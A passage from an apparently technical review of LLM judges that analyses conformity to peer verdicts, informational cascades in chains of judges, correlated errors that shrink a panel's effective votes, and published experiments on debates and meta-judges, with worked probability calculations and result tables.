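By the same reasoning, a judge that takes $c$ points off every answer that agrees with the peers gets $-\tfrac{1}{2}c(p_R - p_W)$. A rough guess for TruthfulQA, based on the classifier, is that nine in ten answers agreed with right peers ($p_R \approx 0.9$) and one in three agreed with wrong ones ($p_W \approx 0.33$). The follower's result is then about $+0.57f$, and the copying penalty's is about $-0.28c$.

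A judge that consistently followed its peers should therefore have had a positive sign on these data, but four of the six judges had a negative one. This is evidence against simple conformity in those four, but not proof. The shares are guesses, because an answer that avoids the false claim need not agree with the right peers. A judge can also follow its peers in one condition and react against them in another.

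In an earlier version of their paper, Guerra and Hu described Mistral-7B as moving towards the position that the peers endorsed, and Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B as moving away from it. In the revised version, they write that $\gamma$ measures the judge's response to the discussion, not whether the judge follows the peers, because their model does not account for whether the rated answer agrees with the peers. For example, a judge that followed the six wrong peers would rate the revised magpie answer higher, and this would count towards a negative $\gamma$.

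Neither explanation of the negative signs is fully convincing. A contrast effect requires the judge to notice which peers are wrong, which the small judges did poorly. A copying penalty requires the judge to suspect copying, but the prompt did not mention that the agent had read the discussion. Splitting the informed ratings by whether the answer agrees with the peers would help separate the explanations, and Guerra and Hu have published the data needed to do so.

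Qwen2.5-7B's near-zero value on TruthfulQA is similarly ambiguous. The discussion may have had no effect on the judge, or it may have made the judge harsher by about the same amount whether the peers were right or wrong, a general shift that the statistical model does not estimate.

### Two effects in one score

A developer who wants to know whether discussion improves a system might compare an informed rating of the answer after discussion with a blind rating of the answer without it. That comparison has two parts:

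$$R_{\text{informed, peers}} - R_{\text{blind, no peers}} = (R_{\text{blind, peers}} - R_{\text{blind, no peers}}) + (R_{\text{informed, peers}} - R_{\text{blind, peers}})$$

The first bracket is the change in the answer and the second is the change in the judge. On ARC-Challenge, the mean blind rating was 4.76 without peers and 4.34 after six wrong peers, so the answers lost 0.42 points. Suppose seeing the discussion then shifts an informed judge's rating by 0.2 points. If the shift is negative, the measured loss would be 0.22 and the system would look fairly robust to bad discussion. If it is positive, the measured loss would be 0.62. Averaging the two gives the right figure here only because the invented shifts are equal and opposite. With real judges, an average can hide the disagreement without removing the bias.

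The same problem affects training. If a developer uses informed ratings as rewards, the system learns from the judge's reaction to the discussion as well as from the quality of its answers.

Blind ratings are a better baseline than informed ones, but these blind judges were unreliable. Krippendorff's alpha for the four open-weight judges was 0.235, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The ratings clustered near the top of the scale, which lowers alpha even when judges rarely differ by much, but with a value this low, one judge's ranking of the answers still does little to predict another's.

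Guerra and Hu also tested the judges on the benchmark's correct answer and the chosen wrong one. Without the correct answer in the prompt as a reference, the judges gave the correct answers an average score of 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32. With the reference, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60. The judges recognized the correct answer on 73.3% of questions without the reference and on 97.5% with it.

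A correct answer without a reference therefore averaged 3.91, while the agents' answers averaged more than 4.1 on every benchmark, even after six wrong peers. The benchmark answers are very short and the agents wrote full explanations, so the judges probably rewarded the explanations despite their instructions. This may also be why blind ratings on ARC-Challenge fell slightly after six right peers, from 4.76 to 4.62, although the answers had moved closer in meaning to the correct one. For this reason, Guerra and Hu put more weight on the difference between right and wrong peers than on how either condition differs from answers given without peers.

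The known answers also fix the quality scale in the statistical model, at +1.5 for a correct answer and −1.5 for a wrong one. When the researchers used ratings made without a reference answer to set the scale, the estimated imbalance between wrong and right peers changed direction, although the usual checks on the computation looked satisfactory. They therefore set the scale using ratings made with a reference in the prompt, but the judges still rated the agents' answers without one. The sizes of the estimates depend on the assumption that the scale carries over from ratings with a reference to ratings without one.

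### How far the result reaches

The findings from the majority-statement experiments still stand, because their cue named the favored answer and many judges moved towards it. But Guerra and Hu's result rules out treating conformity as a fixed trait of model judges that a developer could measure once and subtract. A judge's resistance to one kind of cue is also a poor guide to its resistance to another. Three of Guerra and Hu's open-weight judges showed a different pattern in the prior-score experiment of Kapetanovic and colleagues. Qwen2.5-7B marked answers down after seeing a failing score but had almost no directional reaction to the peers on TruthfulQA, while Llama-3.1-8B ignored the failing score and reacted to the peers on all three benchmarks.

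The peers were scripted and, in two of the three conditions, unanimous. In a real discussion, models give reasons and revise their answers, and the wrong answers come from their own mistakes. The agent also saw its peers only once, so the experiment cannot show what happens when judges read one another over several rounds, as in debates.

The open-weight judges date from 2024 and have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to larger models. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) tested twelve models that answered questions after seeing seven peers' answers, and varied how many of the peers were correct. In Asch's experiments, a single dissenter cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%, but one correct peer left the models' average almost unchanged, at 14.1% against 13.3% without one. Five models, all with 3 to 14 billion parameters, conformed more with a correct peer than without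 one. The largest rise was in Qwen2.5-7B, one of Guerra and Hu's judges. Larger models tended to conform slightly less.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) replaces Asch's lines with words that could fill a gap in a sentence, and compares a model's choices alone with its choices after it sees other participants' answers. The researchers vary how strongly the model already prefers the word the others give, or how close that word is in meaning to the model's own most frequent choice. In both experiments, models answer questions rather than judge answers, so neither can show how a larger judge would react to a discussion. Guerra and Hu's only evidence on a newer judge is the small negative value for GPT-5.4-mini.

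## What theory predicts for a chain of judges

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the cue that a single judge saw. In a chain of judges, each cue is another judge's verdict, and that judge may have seen cues too. Probability theory predicts that about a quarter of chains would settle on the wrong answer even if every judge reasoned perfectly, assuming each is right 70% of the time alone and sees only the earlier verdicts. Panels whose members never see one another's verdicts have a different weakness, which is that their members tend to make the same mistakes.

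### When a judge should follow

Suppose that one of two answers is better and that nothing favors either beforehand. A judge that is right 70% of the time picks A. An earlier judge that is right 80% of the time picked B, and the two judges' mistakes are unrelated. Over 100 such pairs, both judges are right on 56 and both are wrong on 6. They disagree on the other 38, where the 70% judge is right 14 times and the 80% judge 24 times. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

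$$P(\text{own verdict right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.14}{0.38} \approx 0.37$$

The judge should therefore switch to B. If it always follows the better judge, its accuracy rises from 70% to 80%. But its verdict is then a copy of the better judge's, so the two verdicts give a developer only one independent opinion.

In general, an independent verdict from a judge with accuracy $a$ multiplies the odds that its answer is right by $a/(1-a)$, which is 7/3 for a 70% judge and 4 for an 80% judge. Against one opposing verdict from a 60% judge, the 70% judge's own choice still has a 61% chance of being right, so the judge should keep it. Against two opposing verdicts from 65% judges, that chance falls to 40%, so the two weaker judges together outweigh the stronger one.

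The value of an earlier verdict depends on how accurate its source is, as in the break-even calculation for the company's second judge. Real prompts rarely include that accuracy, so the later judge has to estimate it.

### When the earlier verdict is a copy

The rule fails if the earlier verdicts are not independent. Suppose a judge that is 70% accurate favors B but sees nine verdicts for A, all from judges that are also 70% accurate. If the nine judges worked blind, B has about a 0.1% chance of being better. If eight of them copied the first, the nine verdicts provide only one judge's evidence, and B's chance is 50%. The judge would see the same prompt in both cases.

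*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) simulates this problem with many reports that all come from one piece of evidence. In the simulation, a reader who allows for the common origin stays well calibrated, while a reader who assumes the reports are independent becomes more overconfident as reports are added. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) links this mistake to research on "correlation neglect", the human habit of treating repeated information as new.

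Judges can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. If the errors of the 70% and 80% judges have a correlation of 0.4, they disagree on only 23 pairs in 100, and the weaker judge is right on 29% of those, so it still does better by following the stronger one. When the two judges agree, they are right 83% of the time, compared with 90% if their errors are independent.

A later judge is also least likely to catch the mistakes it shares with earlier judges. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a source's error more often when they were already inclined to make it. GPT-4.1 readily repeated the first model's real mistakes on the company's messages, which fits this finding.

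### How a chain of rational judges locks in an error

Judges can start copying each other even if none of them is careless. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) describe people who decide one after another, each with some private information and able to see what the others did. One of their examples is a journal referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper. An informational cascade begins when the next person's best choice is to follow the others, whatever that person's own information suggests.

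Their basic model also applies to judges that choose between answers A and B. Each judge reads the answers and forms a private leaning, which is right with probability $p = 0.7$. It sees every earlier verdict but not the leanings or reasons behind them. It picks the answer that is more likely to be better, and flips a coin if the two are equally likely.

1. Judge 1 has nothing else to go on, so its verdict is its leaning. Suppose it picks A.
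2. Judge 2 picks A if it also leans towards A. If it leans towards B, the evidence is evenly balanced and it flips a coin.
3. Judge 3 may now see two verdicts for A. Judge 2 would have picked A with probability 0.85 if A is better and 0.65 if B is better, so its verdict is weak evidence, but it is evidence. Even if judge 3 leans towards B, the odds for A are (0.7/0.3) × (0.85/0.65) × (0.3/0.7), or about 1.31. A has a 57% chance of being better, and judge 3 picks it.
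4. Judge 4 knows that judge 3 would have picked A in any case, so judge 3's verdict tells it nothing. It is in the same position as judge 3 and also picks A, as does every later judge.

If judge 2 picks B instead, the first two verdicts cancel out and judge 3 starts afresh, as judge 1 did. After two judges, the chain has therefore settled on the right answer with probability $p(1+p)/2 = 0.595$, settled on the wrong one with probability $(1-p)(2-p)/2 = 0.195$, or remains open with probability $p(1-p) = 0.21$. An open chain faces the same three probabilities with the next two judges, so the chance of ending up wrong is

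$$P(\text{wrong cascade}) = \frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2(1-p+p^2)} = \frac{0.195}{0.79} \approx 0.247$$

| Judges so far | Settled on the right answer | Settled on the wrong answer | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| 6 | 74.6% | 24.5% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 75.2% | 24.6% | 0.2% |

Nine blind judges do much better with the same leanings. A majority vote goes wrong only if at most four of them are right:

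$$\sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{9}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{9-k} \approx 0.099$$

The blind panel is wrong 10% of the time and the chain 25%. Even a majority of three blind judges, which is wrong 22% of the time, does slightly better than a chain of any length. Once the chain settles, the later judges' own readings no longer affect the result. Long runs of agreement are therefore weak evidence. When the first two verdicts match, they have a 75% chance of being right, and even a thousand more matching verdicts don't raise it.

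### What the result assumes

The error rate depends heavily on the coin flip. If a judge instead follows its own reading when the evidence is balanced, the next judge can learn more from its verdict. The chain then settles only after two judges in a row have the same reading, and its chance of being wrong falls to $(1-p)^2/(p^2+(1-p)^2)$. The table gives error rates in percent for both tie rules.

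| Accuracy of one judge | One judge | Chain, coin-flip ties | Chain, own reading in ties | Majority of nine blind judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.0 | 36.8 | 30.8 | 26.7 |
| 70% | 30.0 | 24.7 | 15.5 | 9.9 |
| 80% | 20.0 | 14.3 | 5.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

The blind majority does better in every row, but the gap is smaller under the second tie rule. Accuracy in this table means accuracy on the kind of pair being judged, so a judge that scores 90% on a benchmark may still belong in the top row when it compares two strong answers.

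Judges in a real chain also differ in accuracy. In *Steering the Herd* (2025), a judge with accuracy $q$ uses its own reading only while $b$, the chance that A is better given the earlier verdicts, lies between $1-q$ and $q$. In a cascade toward A among 70% judges, $b$ stops at 75%, so an 80% judge that joins late would use its own reading and could correct the chain. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it can be better to put the most accurate decision-makers last, because if the best one goes first, everyone else follows it and the later verdicts add no information.

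Making the first judge slightly more accurate can make the whole chain less accurate. If the first judge is right 71% of the time and the others 70%, the second judge always defers to the first, and the chain's accuracy is 71%. If the first judge is right only 69% of the time, the second uses its own reading, and the chain is right about 80% of the time. These figures assume that the judges know one another's accuracy to the percentage point, so they are a guide to the direction of the effect but not its size.

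The model also lets each judge pass on only a choice. If later judges could see the earlier leanings, a long enough run of contrary leanings would eventually reverse a wrong consensus. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that behavior generally converges on the right action when the range of possible actions is continuous. This suggests that a chain passing on finely graded scores or probabilities should lock in errors less often than one passing on letter verdicts, provided the scores reflect each judge's assessment of the answer.

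Rational weighing is the least realistic assumption. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested it with nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each model received one private clue, such as a patient's symptom, and the decisions of one to three advisers, all with a stated accuracy. The researchers estimated how much weight the models gave each source, where 1 is the weight Bayes' rule prescribes. When clues were 67% or 70% accurate, the models gave too little weight to both their own clue and the advisers. When clues were 55% accurate, they gave their own clue a weight of 0.81 and the advisers a weight above 1.55.

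At those weights, a single adviser outweighs an equally accurate clue. In a chain, judge 2 would copy judge 1 every time, and the last verdict would be no more accurate than the first. But the evidence for a switch at low accuracy is weak, because each accuracy level had its own scenario. The 55% clues appeared only in a legal case, so the legal setting could explain the difference just as well as the uncertainty could.

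The theory also assumes that a judge forms its own leaning before it considers the other judges' verdicts. A language model usually receives the earlier verdict and the answers in the same prompt, so the verdict may affect how it reads the answers. The model would then count the verdict twice, once as evidence and once through its distorted reading of the answers.

### Judges that share mistakes without seeing one another

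The 10% error rate for nine blind judges requires unrelated mistakes. The effective number of votes measures how far a panel falls short of that. If each of $n$ votes has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have error correlation $\bar\rho$, the variance of their average is $\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)\bar\rho\right]$. A panel of independent judges would have the same variance if its size were

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

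The effective number of independent judges falls from $n$ when the judges are uncorrelated to one when they are perfectly correlated. For any average correlation $\bar\rho$ in between, it cannot exceed $1/\bar\rho$, no matter how many judges join.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The main task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three data sets with 100 human labels per item, and counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the most common human label. On the first data set, MNLI, the average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes.

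The table compares the panel's accuracy with that of its best member and with a simulation in which the judges keep their individual error patterns but err independently. SNLI is the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, judges choose which of two hypotheses better explains an event, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two answers.

| Data set | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
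|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best single judge is a little unfair to the panel, since nobody knows which judge is best without the correct labels. Differences in difficulty between items, which the simulation allows for, account for only 7% of the gap between the panel and the independent prediction on MNLI. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, apart from one unstable method that helped on RewardBench and hurt on AlphaNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

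Kohli calls this pattern "herding", but each of the nine judges saw only the item and the instructions, not the other judges' verdicts. High agreement in such a panel is therefore not evidence of a bandwagon effect or of anchoring. On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them.

Kohli also estimated the effective votes of human panels by drawing ten labels per item at random from the 100 human labels. No draw influenced another, but the panels were still worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes, because some items mislead or divide most readers. Language models seem to share further mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors correlate more strongly among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In Kohli's model panel, the developer mattered little, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5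 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

Newer judges also make correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth 1.41 independent votes. Ten open-weight judges (five small models, each with two prompts) were worth 3.75 independent votes on the same pairs.

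The ten weaker judges nevertheless had a majority accuracy of only 60%, compared with 93% for the three strong ones. The effective number of votes measures how much independent information the votes contain and does not predict whether the panel is right. A panel with a low number can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth about 2.6 votes and still beat each of its members. The number also depends on what counts as an error. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, estimated that a 32-judge panel was worth about two votes when they counted wrong labels, but 2.3 to 3.8 when they measured how well it reproduced the spread of human opinion.

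### More votes from the same judge

A cheaper way to form a panel is to ask one model several times. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (July 2026) tested this on LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, had an accuracy of 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. With the four extra votes, it judged about eight more pairs correctly, which is well within sampling error.

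That model is an odd test of voting because it does worse than a coin flip. If its votes were independent, majority voting would lower its accuracy to about 0.445 with three votes and 0.431 with five. Accuracy stayed almost flat because the votes were nearly identical. The error correlation for juries of Qwen3 models was between 0.944 and 0.972, which makes five votes equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes. For juries of MiniMax models, the correlation was 0.66 to 0.71, which makes five votes equivalent to about 1.3.

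Repeated calls can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Lail and Markham gained ten points by averaging eight GPT-5.4 calls, but this may be because their test counted ties as errors, and averaged scores tie less often than whole numbers.

Yang and colleagues predicted jury accuracy much better when they assumed that the chance of a correct vote varies from item to item (a beta-binomial model). Under this model, nine blind judges that are each right 70% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.39, would have a wrong majority 26% of the time, instead of the 10% expected if their errors were independent. Rational judges in a chain can't do better than 26%, because the majority is already the best use of the nine readings, and they need not do worse than the 30% of a single judge. Hiding the judges' verdicts from one another would therefore improve their accuracy by at most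 about four percentage points, because judges that share most of their mistakes have little independent information for a cascade to discard.

### Predictions to test

The theory predicts that a chain should help most when a later judge is clearly more accurate than the earlier ones, makes different mistakes, and sees reasons or graded scores instead of bare labels. Debates pass on reasons, so experiments on them can test part of this prediction. A chain should preserve early errors when judges of similar ability pass on only a label, when the answers being compared are close in quality, and when the prompt presents a tally of verdicts without showing which ones were copied from earlier judges.

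The cleanest test would plant a wrong first verdict. In the model with 70% judges and coin-flip ties, judge 2 would then be wrong 65% of the time, compared with 30% when blind. The end of the chain would be wrong 74% of the time, a modest amplification. If the same wrong vote were added to a panel of eight independent blind judges, the majority would be wrong only 19% of the time. Averaged over right and wrong first verdicts, the chain still makes fewer errors than a single judge, so an experiment that reports only average accuracy could miss the amplification.

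Testing each judge with only one earlier verdict could also miss the way a chain amplifies errors. If judges back their own reading in ties, one planted wrong verdict has no effect on judge 2, which is wrong 30% of the time with or without it. But judge 3 follows the first two verdicts when they match, and the end of the chain is wrong 41% of the time.

An experiment on chains would need at least these measurements:

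- Every judge's blind verdict on every item, which gives its accuracy and its error correlation with the others. Without these, the experiment can't separate influence from shared mistakes.
- Each judge's response to one, two and more earlier verdicts, both right and wrong. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studied models that decide whether to share a post and found that measurements of a single agent predicted how far the post spread, but only if they recorded how the agent responded to the number of contacts who had shared it.
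- Accuracy at each position in the chain, compared with a majority of the blind verdicts.
- Several chains on the same items, to see whether they settle on different answers.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used a design with most of these features. For each of 13 models, 720 agents took turns choosing four of 48 unfamiliar songs, reading the lyrics and deciding which to recommend. Each agent could see the running totals. The researchers ran eight of these sequences in parallel for each way of displaying the totals, plus one with 1,440 independent agents that saw no totals. When the list put the most recommended songs first, for all 13 models the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later share better than the song's share among the independent agents did. On average, the second half of a sequence was no closer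 to the independent agents' ranking than the first half.

Songs have no correct answer, and the agents had assigned tastes, so the experiment measures how far agents depart from their independent opinions, not how often they are wrong. Measuring error in judges with the same design would require items with known correct verdicts.

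## Experiments on debates and meta-judges

Developers combine judges by letting them debate, by passing several verdicts to a meta-judge, or by having someone challenge a judge after it has decided. In the main experiment on debates and meta-judges, debate reportedly amplified the bandwagon effect, while a meta-judge mostly did not. The change in debates was small, however, and could be entirely due to random changes of verdict. Later experiments suggest that much of debate's effect on verdicts also occurs when judges simply look at the item again. Judges often change their verdicts when challenged, and more of these changes are from correct to incorrect than the reverse. No published experiment appears to have tested judges in sequence, each reading the earlier judges' verdicts, on items with known correct answers.

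### A critic and a meta-judge

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of combining judges. In both, a judge scores two answers from 1 to 10, and the higher-scoring answer wins. Equal scores count as a tie.

In the debate, the judge gives its scores and reasons, and a critic responds with objections and scores of its own. The judge then keeps or revises its verdict. This repeats for three rounds, and the judge's last verdict counts. The critic's prompt tells it to find weaknesses, biases and gaps in the earlier evaluations. Ma and colleagues wanted the critic to disagree with the judge, and they strengthened the instruction when smaller models failed to criticize consistently.

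In the other set-up, two to four models judge the pair without seeing one another's verdicts. A meta-judge then reads these verdicts in random order and either selects the best one or writes its own.

Ma and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason like R1. They used 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of chatbot questions, and 439 preference pairs from Ye and colleagues. For the bandwagon test, every agent, including the critic and the meta-judge, saw a majority statement, printed as "90% of people think Assistant 2 gave the better answer."

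The experiment varies only whether a statement about what most people supposedly prefer is present. The critic's objections and the pool of verdicts are present either way. The results can therefore show whether the majority statement has more influence in a group of judges, but not how far one judge follows another.

### What happened to the verdicts

Ma and colleagues report the robustness rate, which they call the consistency rate. The table shows this rate in percent for each pairing of judge and critic, averaged over the two data sets.

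| Judge | Critic | Judge alone | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B | 70.9 | 66.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen 32B | GPT-4o-mini | 70.9 | 64.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | 70.9 | 69.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 32B | DeepSeek-V3 | 70.9 | 61.7 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 74.3 | 66.5 | 70.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 71.6 | 73.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o-mini | 77.6 | 76.6 | 72.4 |
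| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 77.6 | 74.6 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 71.8 | 68.3 | 68.1 |

The first round lowered the rate for every pairing on both data sets, by an average of 4.4 points (95% interval 2.9 to 6.0). After that the average stayed roughly level, apart from a gain of about half a point in the third round. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 18 comparisons as independent although four of the nine pairings share the same single-judge verdicts.

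Although the average stayed level after round 1, individual judges also moved in opposite directions. GPT-4o-mini recovered nearly all of its loss against Llama, while Llama lost one point in its first round against GPT-4o-mini and five by the third. The first-round drop depended heavily on the critic. With the same Qwen judge, it was 1.6 points when Llama was the critic and 9.2 when DeepSeek-V3 was.

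The next table gives the robustness rates of the meta-judges with all four models in the pool.

| Meta-judge | Data | Judging alone | Selecting a verdict | Writing its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | MT-Bench | 0.746 | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Preference pairs | 0.740 | 0.715 | 0.752 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MT-Bench | 0.783 | 0.758 | 0.731 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Preference pairs | 0.768 | 0.754 | 0.722 |
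| DeepSeek-V3 | MT-Bench | 0.748 | 0.735 | 0.733 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Preference pairs | 0.688 | 0.638 | 0.692 |

Each figure is uncertain by about four points, so GPT-4o-mini's three results on the preference pairs are hard to tell apart. Writing a verdict helped GPT-4o-mini and hurt Llama, so these results give developers no general reason to prefer either mode.

DeepSeek-V3's rate of 0.638 on the preference pairs is lower than that of any of the four models judging alone. This can happen because a meta-judge that selects among verdicts may pick one model's verdict without the statement and another's with it, even though neither model's verdict changed.

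Ma and colleagues conclude that a meta-judge's robustness stays within about two percentage points of a single judge's, which holds for the average over the four biases they tested but less well for the bandwagon effect. The table shows the average change in robustness from a single judge, in percentage points. The meta-judge column averages over all pool sizes and both modes.

| Change to the prompt | Debate, round 1 | Meta-judge |
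|---|---|---|
| Swap the two answers | −9.4 | +0.1 |
| Lengthen one answer | −8.4 | −1.1 |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning first | −11.1 | −2.0 |
| Add a majority statement | −4.4 | −2.6 |

The majority statement had the smallest of the four effects in the debate and the largest with a meta-judge. The bandwagon effect differs by less than two points between the two set-ups, while the effect of answer order differs by nearly ten. On these results, a developer worried about majority statements in particular has little reason to prefer either set-up.

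### Whether debate amplified the effect

Ma and colleagues describe the drop in the robustness rate in the first round as an amplification of bias. But the rate doesn't distinguish changes toward the bias from changes away from it, so it also falls when debate changes verdicts for unrelated reasons. Ties add to the problem because a score that moves from 7 to 8 can turn a win into a tie, which counts as a changed verdict.

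A debate with a hostile critic is likely to add unrelated changes. The critic's objections differ a little whenever the prompt does, and the judge must respond to them. A simple calculation shows how few such changes are needed. The single judges kept 73.2% of their verdicts on average. Suppose there are only two possible verdicts, and the debate reverses a random 5% of them in the run without the statement and another 5% in the run with it. The chance that exactly one of the two verdicts on a pair gets reversed is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, and the robustness rate becomes

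$$0.732 \times 0.905 + 0.268 \times 0.095 \approx 0.688$$

This is a drop of 4.4 points, which is the whole of the observed effect.

The step-by-step instruction favours neither answer, so it offers a rough check on how much noise the debate adds. Its robustness rate fell by 11.1 points in the first round. In the same simple model, random reversals of about 9% in each run would produce that drop and would lower the bandwagon figure by almost 8 points. The bandwagon figure actually fell by 4.4 points, so the debate made the judges no more sensitive to a majority statement than to a neutral instruction, and perhaps less. The comparison is not exact, since asking every agent to reason first may also change how the debate goes.

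Ma and colleagues report no blind repetition, even in their appendix. It would not have settled the matter, because with fixed random seeds and a temperature of 0.01, a second run might have reproduced the first almost word for word. A better control would add an irrelevant sentence to the same debate, as Ye and colleagues did with the sentence about pasta when they tested single judges.

To show amplification along the chain, the verdicts would have to move towards the named answer, and move further after the debate than before it. Let $s_t$ be the share of verdicts for the named answer after $t$ rounds with the majority statement, and $b_t$ the share without it. The amplification is then

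$$A_t = (s_t - b_t) - (s_0 - b_0)$$

A positive $A_t$ would mean that the debate increased the statement's influence. If debate only makes verdicts less steady, $A_t$ should be near zero or negative. Ma and colleagues must have the verdicts needed to calculate it. The calculation is especially easy for the preference pairs, because the better answer always comes first. If every statement backed Assistant 2, as the printed one does, amplification would mean that the statements lowered accuracy more after the debate than before it.

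Their printed example does not show amplification either. GPT-4o-mini debates a copy of itself about two answers to a question on Scottish history. The judge first gives Assistant 2 a score of 9 and Assistant 1 a 7, adding that the fuller answer "is likely why it was favored by the majority." Both agents' later scores also favor Assistant 2, and the last verdict is 9 to 6. Despite its instructions, the critic argues only about the size of the scores, never about which answer is better. The statement that the majority favored Assistant 2 may have decided the verdict before the debate began. But the example includes no verdict without that statement, so the judge may have preferred that answer anyway.

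### What a second look does on its own

A judge in a debate both reads someone else's opinion and reconsiders the item. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) separates these two effects for a panel of judges. The panel was unanimous far more often after one round of debate than before. Reconsidering without seeing any peers' responses accounted for 79.6% of the increase on its own. Adding the other judges' real labels, without their arguments, brought the share to 91.5%. Full debate added the last 4.3 percentage points.

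These figures imply that unanimity rose by about 51 points. Roughly 40 came from the second look, 6 from the bare labels and 4 from the arguments, so seeing peers had a modest effect of about ten points. The increase in agreement also has a drawback that an accuracy figure can miss, because developers can use disagreement among judges to find items that need checking, and one round of debate removed much of that disagreement.

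This result fits with the drop in Ma and colleagues' first round. Judges can agree more within one debate and still give different verdicts in two debates that start from slightly different prompts. Without a condition in which the judge reconsiders alone, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the critic.

Some evidence suggests that the critic's role matters. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) found that when groups of judges discussed and agreed on scores for subjective criteria, their scores matched human reference scores less well than a single judge's did. The researchers tested score sharing and unequal roles separately, and the role prompts seemed to be a main cause of the decline. Ma and colleagues also tried a different critic, a model built to ignore the order of the answers. With each round, swapping the answers affected the judge slightly less.

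The best evidence that discussion can amplify a bias comes from judges with equal roles. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), several agents choose the better of two outputs, read a list of the other referees' choices, and revise. One bias the researchers tested was GPT-4's preference for its own outputs. The agents quickly converged on a systematically biased verdict. The consensus and the bias were strong at low temperatures, where the agents' initial answers were similar, and weakened at higher temperatures as the answers varied more.

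The agents already share this bias before the discussion, though. Voting alone can also exaggerate a shared bias. If five independent judges each favor an answer with a probability of 60%, their majority favors it 68% of the time. Only amplification beyond this effect comes from the discussion. The prompt also told the agents to revise their answers based on the others' opinions, which encourages them to conform.

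Debate can also help. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, compared a panel of three agents with a single judge on six benchmarks that ask whether some evidence supports a claim. The panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above the single judge's to 4.4 points below, with a reliable gain on two benchmarks, a reliable loss on one, and inconclusive results on three. Ji does not attribute these differences to debate because the panel and the single judge used different versions of the model. The three agents shared a model and evidence, and their errors were strongly correlated. Ji concludes that such a debate can move the threshold at which a panel accepts a claim without adding independent evidence. Moving the threshold would help on benchmarks where the single judge is too strict or too lenient, and hurt on others.

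### Challenging a judge after its verdict

In a debate, the judge has already given a verdict when the objections arrive. *Jagged Judges* (2026), published by researchers at Meta in August, isolates this situation. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 14 judging tasks covering safety, toxicity, the detection of AI-written text, and answers to political questions. Each judge answered yes or no, or gave a grade from 1 to 5, and then faced a challenge for up to ten turns.

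The researchers first measured how often verdicts change without pressure by repeating prompts, adding meaningless text and swapping the order of arguments. Verdicts changed in 2% to 9% of cases, depending on the judge. The debate experiment lacks this kind of baseline, though the baseline here does not include a neutral request to think again.

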